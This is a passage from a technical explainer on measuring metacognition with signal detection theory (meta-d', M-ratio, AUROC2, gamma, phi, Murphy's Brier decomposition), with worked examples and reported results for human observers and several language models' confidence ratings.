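Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Given d' and $c$, signal detection theory predicts how well confidence should separate right answers from wrong ones. To estimate meta-d', we find the value of d' for which the predicted separation matches the observed one.

First we have to add confidence to the model. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, do this with extra thresholds, called confidence criteria, on either side of $c$. With two confidence levels, an observer who answers "positive" is highly confident if $x$ is also above a second threshold $k$. For "positive" answers, the type 2 rates are then

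$$\text{type 2 hits}=\frac{1-\Phi(k-d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c-d'/2)}\qquad \text{type 2 false alarms}=\frac{1-\Phi(k+d'/2)}{1-\Phi(c+d'/2)}$$

The denominators are the ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, which are 0.80 and 0.30 for our example observer. This observer has a d' of 1.37 and a $c$ of −0.16. With $k$ at 0.8, the type 2 hit rate is 0.453 / 0.80 = 0.57 and the type 2 false-alarm rate is 0.069 / 0.30 = 0.23. So an ideal observer who is highly confident in 57% of the correct "positive" answers should be highly confident in 23% of the wrong "positive" answers.

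Suppose the actual hit rate is 57% and the actual false-alarm rate is 33%. Changing $k$ can't produce both rates, because any value that raises the false-alarm rate to 33% also raises the hit rate above 57%. The curves must be closer together. A d' of 0.96, with $k$ at 0.71 and the type 1 criterion at −0.11, gives both rates. If the ratings on "negative" answers fit the same value, meta-d' is 0.96.

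The type 1 criterion changed from −0.16 to −0.11 because the fit requires the hypothetical observer described by meta-d' to have the same bias as the real one. Maniscalco and Lau define "the same bias" as the same ratio $c/d'$, which is −0.116 in the example. Multiplying this ratio by the meta-d' of 0.96 gives the new criterion of −0.11.

They chose $c/d'$ because the alternatives give strange results when $d'$ changes. Take an observer with a $d'$ of 3 and a criterion of 1, which is two thirds of the way from the midpoint to the centre of the upper curve. If $d'$ falls to 1, the centre of that curve moves to 0.5. Keeping the criterion at 1 would put it well beyond the centre, and keeping the ratio of the two curves' heights constant would move it to 3. Keeping $c/d'$ constant moves it to 0.33, which is again two thirds of the way to the centre.

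Real data usually have more confidence levels, and no value of meta-d' fits all of them exactly. Researchers then choose the value that makes the observed ratings most probable. Let $n_{ysr}$ be the number of times the observer gave confidence $y$ after answering $r$ when the truth was $s$. The likelihood of the ratings is proportional to

$$L=\prod_{y,s,r}P(y\mid s,r)^{\,n_{ysr}}$$

Each probability is an area between two neighbouring confidence criteria, divided by the whole area on that side of the type 1 criterion. A computer searches for the meta-d' and confidence criteria that maximise $L$, keeping the criteria in order and $c/d'$ at its observed value. A scale with $K$ levels needs $K-1$ confidence criteria for each of the two answers, so fitting a four-point scale means estimating six criteria and meta-d'. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) fits the same model with a Bayesian method that returns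 a range of plausible values as well as a best estimate.

The likelihood is the probability of the observer's confidence ratings given their answers. It doesn't include the probability of the answers themselves, so the fitted model can have hit and false-alarm rates (0.72 and 0.36 in our example) that differ from the real ones (0.80 and 0.30).

Maniscalco and Lau tested the procedure on ten million simulated trials. Their simulated observer had a d' of 2 and used a four-point confidence scale. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence after the observer answered but before it rated its confidence. This made the ratings less informative without affecting the answers. The fit gave a meta-d' of 1.07.

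### Reading the M-ratio

Meta-d' and d' have the same units, so we can divide meta-d' by d' to get the M-ratio, which in our example is 0.96 / 1.37 = 0.70. Fleming and Lau would read this as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence behind the answers lost by the time the observer rates confidence in them.

An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as they could be under the theory, given the answers. The ratio does not measure how good the observer is at the task. Someone with a d' of 0.5 and a meta-d' of 0.5 has an M-ratio of 1, even though their confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right.

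Values above 1 are possible if the observer rates an answer using information that did not affect the answer itself. Fleming mentions hunches, further processing of the stimulus, and knowledge of other influences on performance. For example, people sometimes realise just after pressing a button that it was the wrong one.

Meta-d' is more useful for deciding which answers to trust, and the M-ratio for studying how well a system monitors itself. Maniscalco and Lau imagine two observers who both have a meta-d' of 1, one with a d' of 1 and the other with a d' of 2. Their ratings separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, but the first observer makes full use of the evidence and the second uses only half. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as when Servajean and Servajean describe two model-task combinations, one with the higher AUROC2 and the other with the higher M-ratio.

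We also can't identify the cause of a low M-ratio from the ratio alone, because noise in the evidence and confidence criteria that shift from one question to the next both lower it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, warns against assuming that a value below 1 means lost information or a value above 1 means extra information, partly because mixing easy and hard questions can also change the ratio.

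Random error also affects estimates of the M-ratio. *metasignal* (Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that includes a simulated observer. This observer uses the same evidence for its answers and its confidence, so its true M-ratio is 1. With 800 trials, the package estimates a d' of 1.93, a meta-d' of 1.84 and an M-ratio of 0.955.

We can't calculate meta-d' for Models A, B and C because their table doesn't record which of two possible answers was correct each time. For open-ended questions, some researchers treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories, but Servajean and Servajean caution that the signal detection model's assumptions may not hold there. AUROC2 isn't limited to questions with two possible answers.

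### When the curves have different widths

So far we have assumed that both bell curves have the same standard deviation, but this may be wrong. For instance, when people in memory experiments judge whether a word was on a list they studied, the evidence usually varies more for words that were on the list than for new words.

We can check by plotting $z(\text{hits})$ against $z(\text{false alarms})$ for several type 1 criteria. If the curve for negative cases has centre $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and the one for positive cases has $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$, then

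$$z(\text{false alarms})=\frac{\mu_1-c}{\sigma_1}\qquad z(\text{hits})=\frac{\mu_2-c}{\sigma_2}$$

Raising $c$ by one unit lowers the first quantity by $1/\sigma_1$ and the second by $1/\sigma_2$, so the points lie on a straight line with slope $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. A slope of 1 means that the two distributions are equally wide, and a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for positive cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) gives about 0.80 as the typical slope in human recognition memory. It also reports slopes below 1 for three language models, based on comparing the evidence for right and wrong answers.

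To get several points on this line, researchers can change the rewards or the proportion of positive cases, which makes people shift their criterion. That takes a lot of trials, so researchers often use confidence ratings instead. With two confidence levels, they get three points by counting as "positive" first only the highly confident "positive" answers, then all "positive" answers, and then everything except the highly confident "negative" answers.

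The shortcut is seriously flawed for studying confidence. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer with a slope of 0.7 and no added noise in its confidence. They then analysed the data as if the curves had equal widths, estimating meta-d' separately for each answer. The estimated d' was 1.7, while meta-d' was 1.05 for one answer and 2.40 for the other. The observer seemed bad at judging one kind of answer and better than ideal at judging the other, but this difference came only from the unequal widths of the curves.

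The same confusion arises in the other direction. When they gave the two curves equal widths but added noise to the confidence for one answer only, the points fell close to a line with a slope of 0.75. We can't tell from ratings alone whether the curves differ in width or the confidence for one answer is noisier. Maniscalco, in *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, therefore recommends assuming equal widths unless the slope comes from an experiment that shifted the type 1 criterion directly.

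### Gamma, phi and two process models

Psychologists used simpler measures long before meta-d'. Phi is the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Gamma uses the same pairs of right and wrong answers as AUROC2 but leaves out ties. It is the difference between the number of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence and the number in which the wrong answer does, divided by their sum. For Model C, gamma is (1,296 − 96) / (1,296 + 96) = 0.86, and phi is 0.53. Both equal 1 for Model B and are undefined for Model A, whose confidence never varies.

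Both are flawed because they change with the observer's general willingness to express confidence. The table shows this for one ideal observer, with a d' of 2 and a criterion of zero, who becomes increasingly reluctant to say "high".

| Confidence criteria | Type 2 hits | Type 2 false alarms | Gamma | Phi | Type 2 d' | Meta-d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 1.12 | 2 |
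| ±1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 1.30 | 2 |
| ±1.5 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 1.42 | 2 |

The observer has the same information in every row, yet gamma suggests that its self-monitoring is improving and phi that it is getting worse. AUROC2 is steadier if the scale has enough levels to trace the whole curve, but with only two levels it also changes, from 0.70 to 0.73 to 0.66.

Meta-d' avoids this problem in theory, but it describes the quality of the ratings without explaining how they went wrong. Two newer measures, both included in Rahnev's comparison of 17 measures, come from models of the process that produces the ratings. The first, meta-noise, is how much the confidence criteria (the thresholds for each confidence level) vary randomly from trial to trial. In the model behind it, the observer answers as usual, and only the confidence criteria vary. They follow a lognormal distribution,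 which is never negative, so a confidence criterion can't end up on the wrong side of the type 1 criterion.

Meta-uncertainty comes from a model called CASANDRE, which assumes that people don't know exactly how noisy their own evidence is. Someone who underestimates the noise on a given trial is too confident, and someone who overestimates it isn't confident enough. Meta-uncertainty is the typical size of this error across trials.

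Lower values of both measures mean better self-monitoring. The two seem to measure different weaknesses, since their correlation across people was only 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in the three datasets where Rahnev compared them. Each can handle several difficulty levels in one model, so they suit experiments that mix easy and hard questions. But neither can go below zero, so they have no equivalent of an M-ratio above 1 and can't describe an observer who learns something new after answering.

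## Does dividing by task skill isolate self-knowledge?

The M-ratio divides meta-d' by d' so that researchers can compare self-monitoring between observers of different skill. If the division works, an observer's M-ratio should stay the same when the questions get easier. Most tests so far have used people, for whom the division removes most but not all of the effect of skill.

### Seventeen measures on human data

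Rahnev used six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments in which people make decisions and rate their confidence in them. All six used two-choice perceptual tasks, such as deciding whether a grid held more X's or more O's. Five of the 17 measures were raw: meta-d', AUROC2, gamma, phi, and the confidence gap, which is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. For each raw measure, Rahnev calculated the value that signal detection theory predicts from a person's d' and criterion. Dividing the observed value by this prediction gave five ratios, and subtracting the prediction gave five differences. For meta-d', the prediction is d', so the ratio is the M-ratio and the difference is M-diff. The remaining two measures were meta-noise and meta-uncertainty.

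Rahnev compared easy and hard trials in three of the datasets, which covered 970 people. To test whether a measure depends on how readily people express confidence, Rahnev also regrouped their ratings so that the same answers had higher or lower confidence. The table gives both effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

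| Measure | Easier task: raw | Easier task: ratio | Easier task: difference | Higher ratings: raw | Higher ratings: ratio | Higher ratings: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | −0.18 | −0.58 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 | −0.39 | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.11 | −0.39 | −0.61 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Phi | 1.34 | −0.17 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
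| Confidence gap | 1.81 | −0.23 | −0.55 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Every raw measure rises steeply on easier tasks. Dividing by task skill removes most of this rise but slightly overcorrects. All five ratios were lower on easier tasks in all three datasets, though only nine of the 15 drops were statistically significant. Subtracting task skill overcorrects more, and all 15 of its drops were significant.

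Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, uses an extreme case to show the problem with subtraction. Someone who picks confidence ratings at random has a meta-d' of zero at any level of skill. Their M-ratio is also zero, as it should be, but their M-diff is minus d', so it falls as their skill rises. Liu and colleagues list M-diff beside the M-ratio as a measure of efficiency for language models, but Rahnev and Guggenmos both advise against using M-diff to correct for skill.

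The M-ratio also rises a little when people give higher ratings, so it doesn't fully separate self-monitoring from general confidence either. The gamma ratio looks slightly better in both halves of the table, but Rahnev saw no strong reason to replace an established measure with it. Meta-noise and meta-uncertainty depended only weakly on difficulty, with absolute effect sizes of 0.29 and 0.06. But meta-uncertainty was much noisier than the other measures, and noise shrinks Cohen's d, which may partly explain its small effect. Rahnev advises keeping the M-ratio as the default and checking results with meta-noise or meta-uncertainty when differences in skill or average confidence could explain them.

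Guggenmos had found a similar overcorrection across a wider range of studies. Among 1,757 people with at least 400 trials each, the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d'. Random noise in reported confidence may be one cause. In a simulation in the same paper with a moderate, fixed amount of this noise, the M-ratio is near zero when the observer is almost guessing, climbs until d' is around 2, and then slowly declines. Guggenmos also points out that skill and self-monitoring may go together in people. If they do, a perfect correction for skill would remove part of what researchers are trying to measure.

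### Which of these results carry over to software?

Rahnev also tested whether people's scores stay consistent. Scores calculated separately from odd and even trials had correlations above 0.83 for all 17 measures at 100 trials, but the average correlation was only 0.42 at 50 trials. Scores from different days agreed much less. In the one dataset with several days of testing, which covered 70 people, the M-ratio's day-to-day agreement was 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, compared with 0.84 for d' with 400.

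The day-to-day agreement of 0.42 mostly reflects the people tested. It depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on measurement error. If everyone had nearly the same M-ratio, small errors would be enough to reshuffle their ranking. People also change from day to day, whereas the answers of a fixed version of a language model with the same prompts and settings vary only through random sampling, which researchers can measure by running the test again. The 0.42 therefore doesn't show how much a model's M-ratio will vary. A new version of the model or a new prompt could still change its M-ratio, but researchers have to test for that directly.

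The effect sizes in the table don't transfer directly to AI models either, because their unit is the spread of scores among people. The raw measures should also rise on easier tasks for models, since signal detection theory predicts this for any observer. The slight overcorrection is less certain to carry over, because nobody has established what causes it in people.

When d' is close to zero, a small error in it changes the M-ratio a lot, for people and AI models alike. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, Guggenmos found that 4% of M-ratios were negative and 10% were above 1.5. In simulations with 400 to 600 trials, the M-ratios from two sessions correlated at about 0.8 when observers got 80% right, but at only about 0.4 when they got 60% right. At 60% accuracy, it took around 1,000 trials to reach a correlation of even 0.6. Guggenmos recommends at least 400 trials and an accuracy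 of about 80%. A language model can answer thousands of questions, so getting enough trials is easier than getting the right accuracy.

Mixed difficulty may be a bigger problem when testing software than when testing people. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found that experiments which keep adjusting the difficulty produce higher scores on AUROC2, phi, meta-d', the M-ratio and M-diff than experiments with a single level. An observer can score well just by giving higher confidence to questions that are plainly easier than others. Psychologists can keep difficulty steady by holding the contrast of an image constant, but collections of real sentences or exam questions nearly always mix easy and hard items.

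### Three models on three tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured the M-ratios of GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, all released in 2025. In separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They gave each answer with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 items for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other tasks. The sentiment task had more items because the models got about 95% right, which left few errors to analyse.

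| Task | Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
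| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly below 1, although the mix of easy and hard sentences may have raised them somewhat. GPT-5's M-ratio barely changes from task to task, while its AUROC2 ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. GPT-5 would seem to monitor itself much better on sentiment than on the other tasks if AUROC2 were the only measure.

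Mistral's M-ratio ranges from 0.69 to 0.90 across tasks, so a score on one task can't stand for a model's self-monitoring in general. The overcorrection in the human data can't explain this variation, because M-ratio fell as skill rose in that data, while Mistral's is highest on the task it does best. DeepSeek has a lower M-ratio than GPT-5 on every task, though the difference is inconclusive on the missing "the" task. However, DeepSeek ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off while GPT-5 used its default reasoning setting, so the comparison is partly between settings.

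AUROC2 and the M-ratio give opposite rankings in one comparison. DeepSeek judging sentiment has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). DeepSeek's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better in absolute terms, with a meta-d' of 2.25 against 1.77. But its d' is also higher, at 3.24 against 2.30, which means it had much more evidence to draw on, and its ratings reflected a smaller share of that evidence.

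Servajean and Servajean attribute the lower AUROC2 to Mistral's lower d', but that is probably only part of the explanation. With a criterion of zero and a very fine confidence scale, an ideal observer would have an AUROC2 of about 0.92 at DeepSeek's d' and 0.83 at Mistral's, a smaller gap than the observed one. The models used the full five-point scale only for sentiment. On the other tasks, more pairs of right and wrong answers shared a rating, and AUROC2 counts each tied pair as half.

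The M-ratio also doesn't measure whether a model acts on its uncertainty, which the experiments with a stated risk tested separately. When the risk moved from one answer to the other, GPT-5's criterion for sentiment shifted by 1.56, but DeepSeek's by only 0.18. Most shifts were in the cautious direction, and d' usually changed little. Switching choices at random to avoid the risky answer would have lowered d', so the models seem to have switched mainly where their evidence was weak.

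### Questions without two options

The M-ratio has no clear meaning for most questions people ask a chatbot, because those questions don't offer a choice between two answers. A model answering "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" isn't telling two kinds of case apart, so there is no d' to divide by.

One workaround is to treat right answers and wrong answers as the two kinds of case. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains why this fails and withdraws the M-ratios reported in its earlier versions. The only data are the confidence scores of the right and wrong answers, so the middle of the confidence scale has to serve as the criterion. Confidence in the upper half counts as the response "right", and confidence in the lower half as "wrong". So d' measures how far apart the confidence scores of right and wrong answers are. Meta-d' measures the same distance using the finer ratings within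 each half, so the ratio comes out near 1 whether confidence separates right from wrong answers well or badly. It departs from 1 mainly when the scores of right and wrong answers differ in spread. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the slope that measures this difference.

A low score on a multiple-choice task with many options may reflect the structure of the task rather than poor self-monitoring. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) models an observer whose possible answers vary along more and more dimensions. The added dimensions don't change how often the observer is right, but they make its confidence in right and wrong decisions more similar, which lowers its measured efficiency.

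Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, avoid this problem by turning each multiple-choice question into several two-choice ones. They pair the correct option with each wrong option, in both orders, and ask the model for an answer and its confidence. Their measure, DMC, is essentially the M-ratio. They fit it differently, minimising squared errors, holding the criterion itself constant instead of its ratio to d', and requiring accuracy to rise with every step in confidence.

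Wang and colleagues tested DMC on eight datasets, including mathematics, medicine and business ethics. GPT-4 averaged 0.55, GPT-3.5 0.48 and Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 0.32. The scores hardly changed between subjects. With one simple prompt for confidence, GPT-3.5 scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets, while its AUROC and calibration error varied widely. They take this steadiness as evidence that DMC separates self-monitoring from skill, but a measure that gave a model the same number regardless of its ratings would also pass that test. The steadiness is also surprising because Mistral's M-ratio varied by 0.20 between tasks with at least 10,000 questions each. DMC still needs answer options, so it doesn't work for open-ended questions.

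*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) uses a measure that does not depend on the bell curves. It is the number of bits by which knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right. In Dayan's example, a person got 855 of 998 answers right, which leaves 0.593 bits of uncertainty about each one. The person got 415 of 420 high-confidence answers right and 440 of 578 low-confidence answers right. Knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty by 0.094 bits.

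Dayan gives two ways to convert this into a measure of efficiency. The first divides it by the bits that an ideal observer with the same d' would provide. The result is close to the M-ratio in ordinary cases but, like the M-ratio, requires a d'. The second divides it by the total uncertainty, which gives 0.094 / 0.593 = 0.16 in the example, and requires only the list of confidences and outcomes. Cacioli uses the second for open-ended questions. Fitousi (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, disputes that Dayan's measure suits tasks with many options and proposes a variant that also records which stimulus appeared and which response the person chose. That variant works best with a fixed set of stimuli and responses, which open-ended questions lack.

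However, dividing by total uncertainty doesn't remove the effect of skill. An ideal observer with a d' of 1 provides 0.052 of the 0.89 bits available, for a score of 0.06. One with a d' of 2 scores about 0.19, although both use their evidence perfectly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this version to models' answers and cautions that it is not fully independent of accuracy.

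### When is it useful to divide out skill?

Someone deciding which answers to trust has little reason to divide by task skill. A model with a d' of 3 and an M-ratio of 0.7 makes far fewer errors than one with a d' of 1 and an M-ratio of 1. Its confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones better, since its meta-d' is 2.1 and the other model's is 1.

The M-ratio is more useful to developers, because a low value suggests that a model's confidence could improve without the model getting better at the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored 0.36 when it stated its confidence and 0.72 when they used the agreement among several of its answers. Much of the shortfall therefore came from how they measured confidence.

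Researchers who compare successive models also need to correct for skill, because AUROC2 tends to rise with accuracy. On two-choice tasks, the M-ratio removes most of this effect. On open-ended questions, the safest approach for now is to compare models with similar accuracy on the same questions, or at least to report accuracy with every measure of discrimination.

Skill can also be the wrong standard when confidence draws on information that wasn't used for the answer, as when a model answers from memory and then looks the answer up before rating its confidence. Dayan simulated an observer with a d' of only 1 whose confidence used much better evidence. Its M-ratio was 4.5, and its confidence provided 12 times as many bits as an ideal observer with that d' could. Yet its confidence removed only about 70% of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct. The first two figures are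 high largely because the answers used poor evidence.

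## How do the two sets of measures correspond?

Most measures in psychology and weather forecasting have a rough counterpart in the other field, because both fields start from the same list of confidences and outcomes. The forecasters' reliability term roughly reflects where an observer places its confidence criteria, and their resolution term roughly reflects how well the observer's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychology's practice of dividing by task skill has no close equivalent in weather forecasting. The counterparts don't always match, and when they don't, two people with the same data can reach different conclusions about a model.

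### One table, two directions

All of Model C's results fit in a table with four counts.

| Confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| 40% | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Murphy's terms come from reading across the rows, and AUROC2 from reading down the columns. Bayes' rule converts one reading into the other. Let $h_k$ be the share of right answers that have confidence level $k$, and $f_k$ the share of wrong answers that do. Then

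$$\frac{a_k}{1-a_k}=\frac{\bar a}{1-\bar a}\times\frac{h_k}{f_k}$$

where $a_k$ is the accuracy at that level and $\bar a$ is base accuracy, as before. For Model C the base odds are 70/30 = 2.33. At 90% confidence the ratio $h_k/f_k$ is 0.771/0.2 = 3.86, and multiplying the two gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. At 40% confidence the ratio is 0.286, which gives odds of 0.67, or 40%.

The ratio $h_k/f_k$ is also the slope of one segment of the type 2 ROC curve. Model C's curve starts with a slope of 3.86, then flattens to 0.286. The curve and the base accuracy together therefore determine the accuracy at every confidence level and the resolution term. Only the reliability term also requires the confidence numbers.

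If accuracy rises with every step in confidence, the curve gets flatter all the way from left to right. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that curves from real data almost never do this perfectly, because a few confidence levels end up out of order.

### Calibration and the placement of criteria

The table below uses the same ideal observer as the earlier test of gamma and phi, with a d' of 2 and a type 1 criterion of zero. The observer reports 96% confidence when the evidence lies beyond a confidence criterion on either side of zero, and 72% otherwise. The table shows what happens when that confidence criterion moves.

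| Confidence criteria | Accuracy at 96% | Accuracy at 72% | Reliability | Resolution | Meta-d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 91% | 62% | 0.004 | 0.016 | 2 |
| ±1 | 96% | 72% | 0.000 | 0.015 | 2 |
| ±1.5 | 98% | 78% | 0.002 | 0.009 | 2 |

With criteria at ±1, the observer is calibrated. Looser criteria put weaker evidence in the 96% group and make the observer overconfident at both levels. Stricter criteria make it underconfident. Meta-d' stays at 2 in all three cases.

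The observer with loose criteria could also become calibrated by reporting 91% and 62% instead. Miscalibration is therefore a mismatch between the criteria and the reported numbers, and we can't tell from the list of answers whether the criteria or the numbers are wrong.

Changing the numbers affects only the reliability term. Moving the criteria also affects resolution, which drops to 0.009 in the last row because most answers now share the lower level. So calibration corresponds only loosely to the criteria even for an ideal observer, at least one with only two levels.

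Ferrell and McGoey connected signal detection with calibration in this way in 1980. *Calibration of Sensory and Cognitive Judgments* (1994) calls their theory the decision variable partition model, because the observer divides a scale of internal evidence into sections and attaches a probability to each. Ferrell and McGoey applied the theory to general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liquor or a precious stone. If we also assume that the criteria stay the same when the questions change, the theory reproduces the hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. We can see this by keeping our observer's criteria at ±1 and its probabilities at 96% and 72% while changing d'.

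| d' | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 69% |
| 2 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 89% | 93% |

Accuracy rises by 24 percentage points, but average confidence rises by only 8. Calibration therefore depends on task skill as well as on the criteria, and a model that looks overconfident on a harder test may be using its confidence scale in the same way as before.

Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman (1995) argued in *Reply to William R. Ferrell's paper* that the model only restates the hard–easy effect, because any data with that effect will look like a failure to adjust the criteria. It doesn't explain why people put their criteria where they do. Their experiments also contradicted the assumption of fixed criteria. People compared weights and rectangles in four sets of varying difficulty, with accuracy between 67% and 89%, and were underconfident by roughly 12 to 15 points in every set.

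However, Bjorkman and colleagues accepted one prediction that follows from the model wherever the criteria are placed. People who report guessing between two options should be right more often than wrong, because even the lowest confidence level covers some evidence in favour of the chosen answer. In the sensory experiments they reviewed, such guesses were right about twice as often as wrong.

In the 1980 model, a calibration curve can be derived from discrimination and a set of criteria. *A signal detection framework for the evaluation of probabilistic forecasts* (Levi, 1985) starts instead from forecasts and applies signal detection to them, warning that this could lead to different conclusions about forecasting ability.

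### Resolution depends on base accuracy

Suppose someone randomly deletes wrong answers from Model C's test until 90% of the remaining answers are right. The model still gives 90% confidence to 77% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones.

| | Base accuracy 70% | Base accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 90% confidence | 90% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy at 40% confidence | 40% | 72% |
| AUROC2 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
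| Reliability | 0 | 0.033 |
| Resolution | 0.060 | 0.013 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.11 |

AUROC2 stays the same because it compares right answers with wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Resolution falls by nearly four fifths. Model C also stops being calibrated, although its behaviour hasn't changed, because 90% and 40% were the correct figures only for a test with 70% base accuracy.

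With two confidence levels, we can write resolution in terms of the type 2 hit rate $h$, the type 2 false-alarm rate $f$ and the share $m$ of answers with high confidence. Bayes' rule gives the difference in accuracy between the two levels as $\bar a(1-\bar a)(h-f)/[m(1-m)]$. The variance of something with two values is $m(1-m)$ times the squared difference between them, so

$$\text{Resolution}=\frac{[\bar a(1-\bar a)]^2\,(h-f)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

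At 70% base accuracy this is 0.21² × 0.571² / 0.24 = 0.06. Raising base accuracy to 90% cuts the factor $[\bar a(1-\bar a)]^2$ from 0.044 to 0.008.

The Brier score improves from 0.15 to 0.11 even though both calibration and resolution get worse, because the uncertainty term falls by more. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) identifies versions of the squared error that do not depend on the base rate. We average the squared error separately over right and wrong answers. For Model C, these averages are 0.09 and 0.29 in both tests. The Brier score weights them by base accuracy, so it changes from 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.29 to 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.29.

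Whether the fall in resolution is a defect depends on what one wants to measure. On a test with few errors, confidence can only slightly improve predictions of which answers are right, and the resolution term measures that improvement. Model C separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before, so AUROC2 is the better measure for someone who wants to know whether that ability has declined.

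But base accuracy rarely changes on its own outside examples like this one. Easier questions also change the evidence behind the answers, so AUROC2 still rises with skill.

Because the formula squares $h-f$, weak discrimination also looks weaker on the resolution scale. In Foulley's football forecasts, the resolution term was about 18 times as large for home wins as for draws, but the areas under the ROC curve were 0.80 and 0.62, respectively. The draw forecasts ranked matches noticeably better than chance, which we might miss if we judged them by resolution alone.

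*Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment* (Yaniv, Yates and Smith, 1991) also links the two fields, by expressing Murphy's resolution as a percentage of variance explained. In its simplest form, this percentage is resolution divided by the uncertainty term, which for Model C is 0.06 / 0.21 = 29%. With only two confidence levels, it equals the square of phi, the psychologists' correlation between confidence and correctness, which is 0.53 for Model C.

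Yaniv and colleagues corrected their measure for statistical bias and showed that it is related to Pearson's chi-square, the standard test of whether two columns of a table differ by more than chance. Multiplying 0.286 by the number of answers, 100, gives 28.6, the chi-square statistic for Model C's table. Dividing by the uncertainty term does not remove the effect of base accuracy. In the filtered test, the percentage is only 14%.

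### Resolution doesn't depend on order

Swapping Model C's two confidence values in the original test gives 40% confidence to the 60 answers that are mostly right and 90% to the 40 that are mostly wrong. Resolution is still 0.06, because the accuracies in the two groups are still 90% and 40%, but AUROC2 drops from 0.786 to 0.214.

In Murphy's split, all of the damage counts as miscalibration. The reliability term rises from 0 to 0.25, and recalibration would repair it completely by replacing 40% with 90% and 90% with 40%. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a form of recalibration that can merge neighbouring levels but can't reverse their order. Applied to the swapped model, it has to merge the two levels into one of 70%, which leaves no discrimination.

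| Split of the swapped model's score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Order-preserving | 0.19 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

The two splits agree if accuracy never falls as confidence rises, as with the original Model C.

A model whose confidence scale is entirely reversed is easy to spot because its AUROC2 is below 0.5. A scale that is only partly out of order is harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to 50 answers, of which 30 are right; 80% to another 30, of which 27 are right; and 100% to the last 20, of which 13 are right. Its AUROC2 is 0.58, which looks like ordinary weak discrimination. Murphy's resolution term is 0.0175, but the order-preserving method, which merges the top two levels, gives only 0.010. The difference is information that a reader could use only after learning that this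 model's answers at 100% confidence are right less often than those at 80%.

Murphy's term therefore suits a developer who will recalibrate the model with plenty of data. For users who will simply treat higher numbers as better, AUROC2 or the order-preserving term describes the confidence more accurately.

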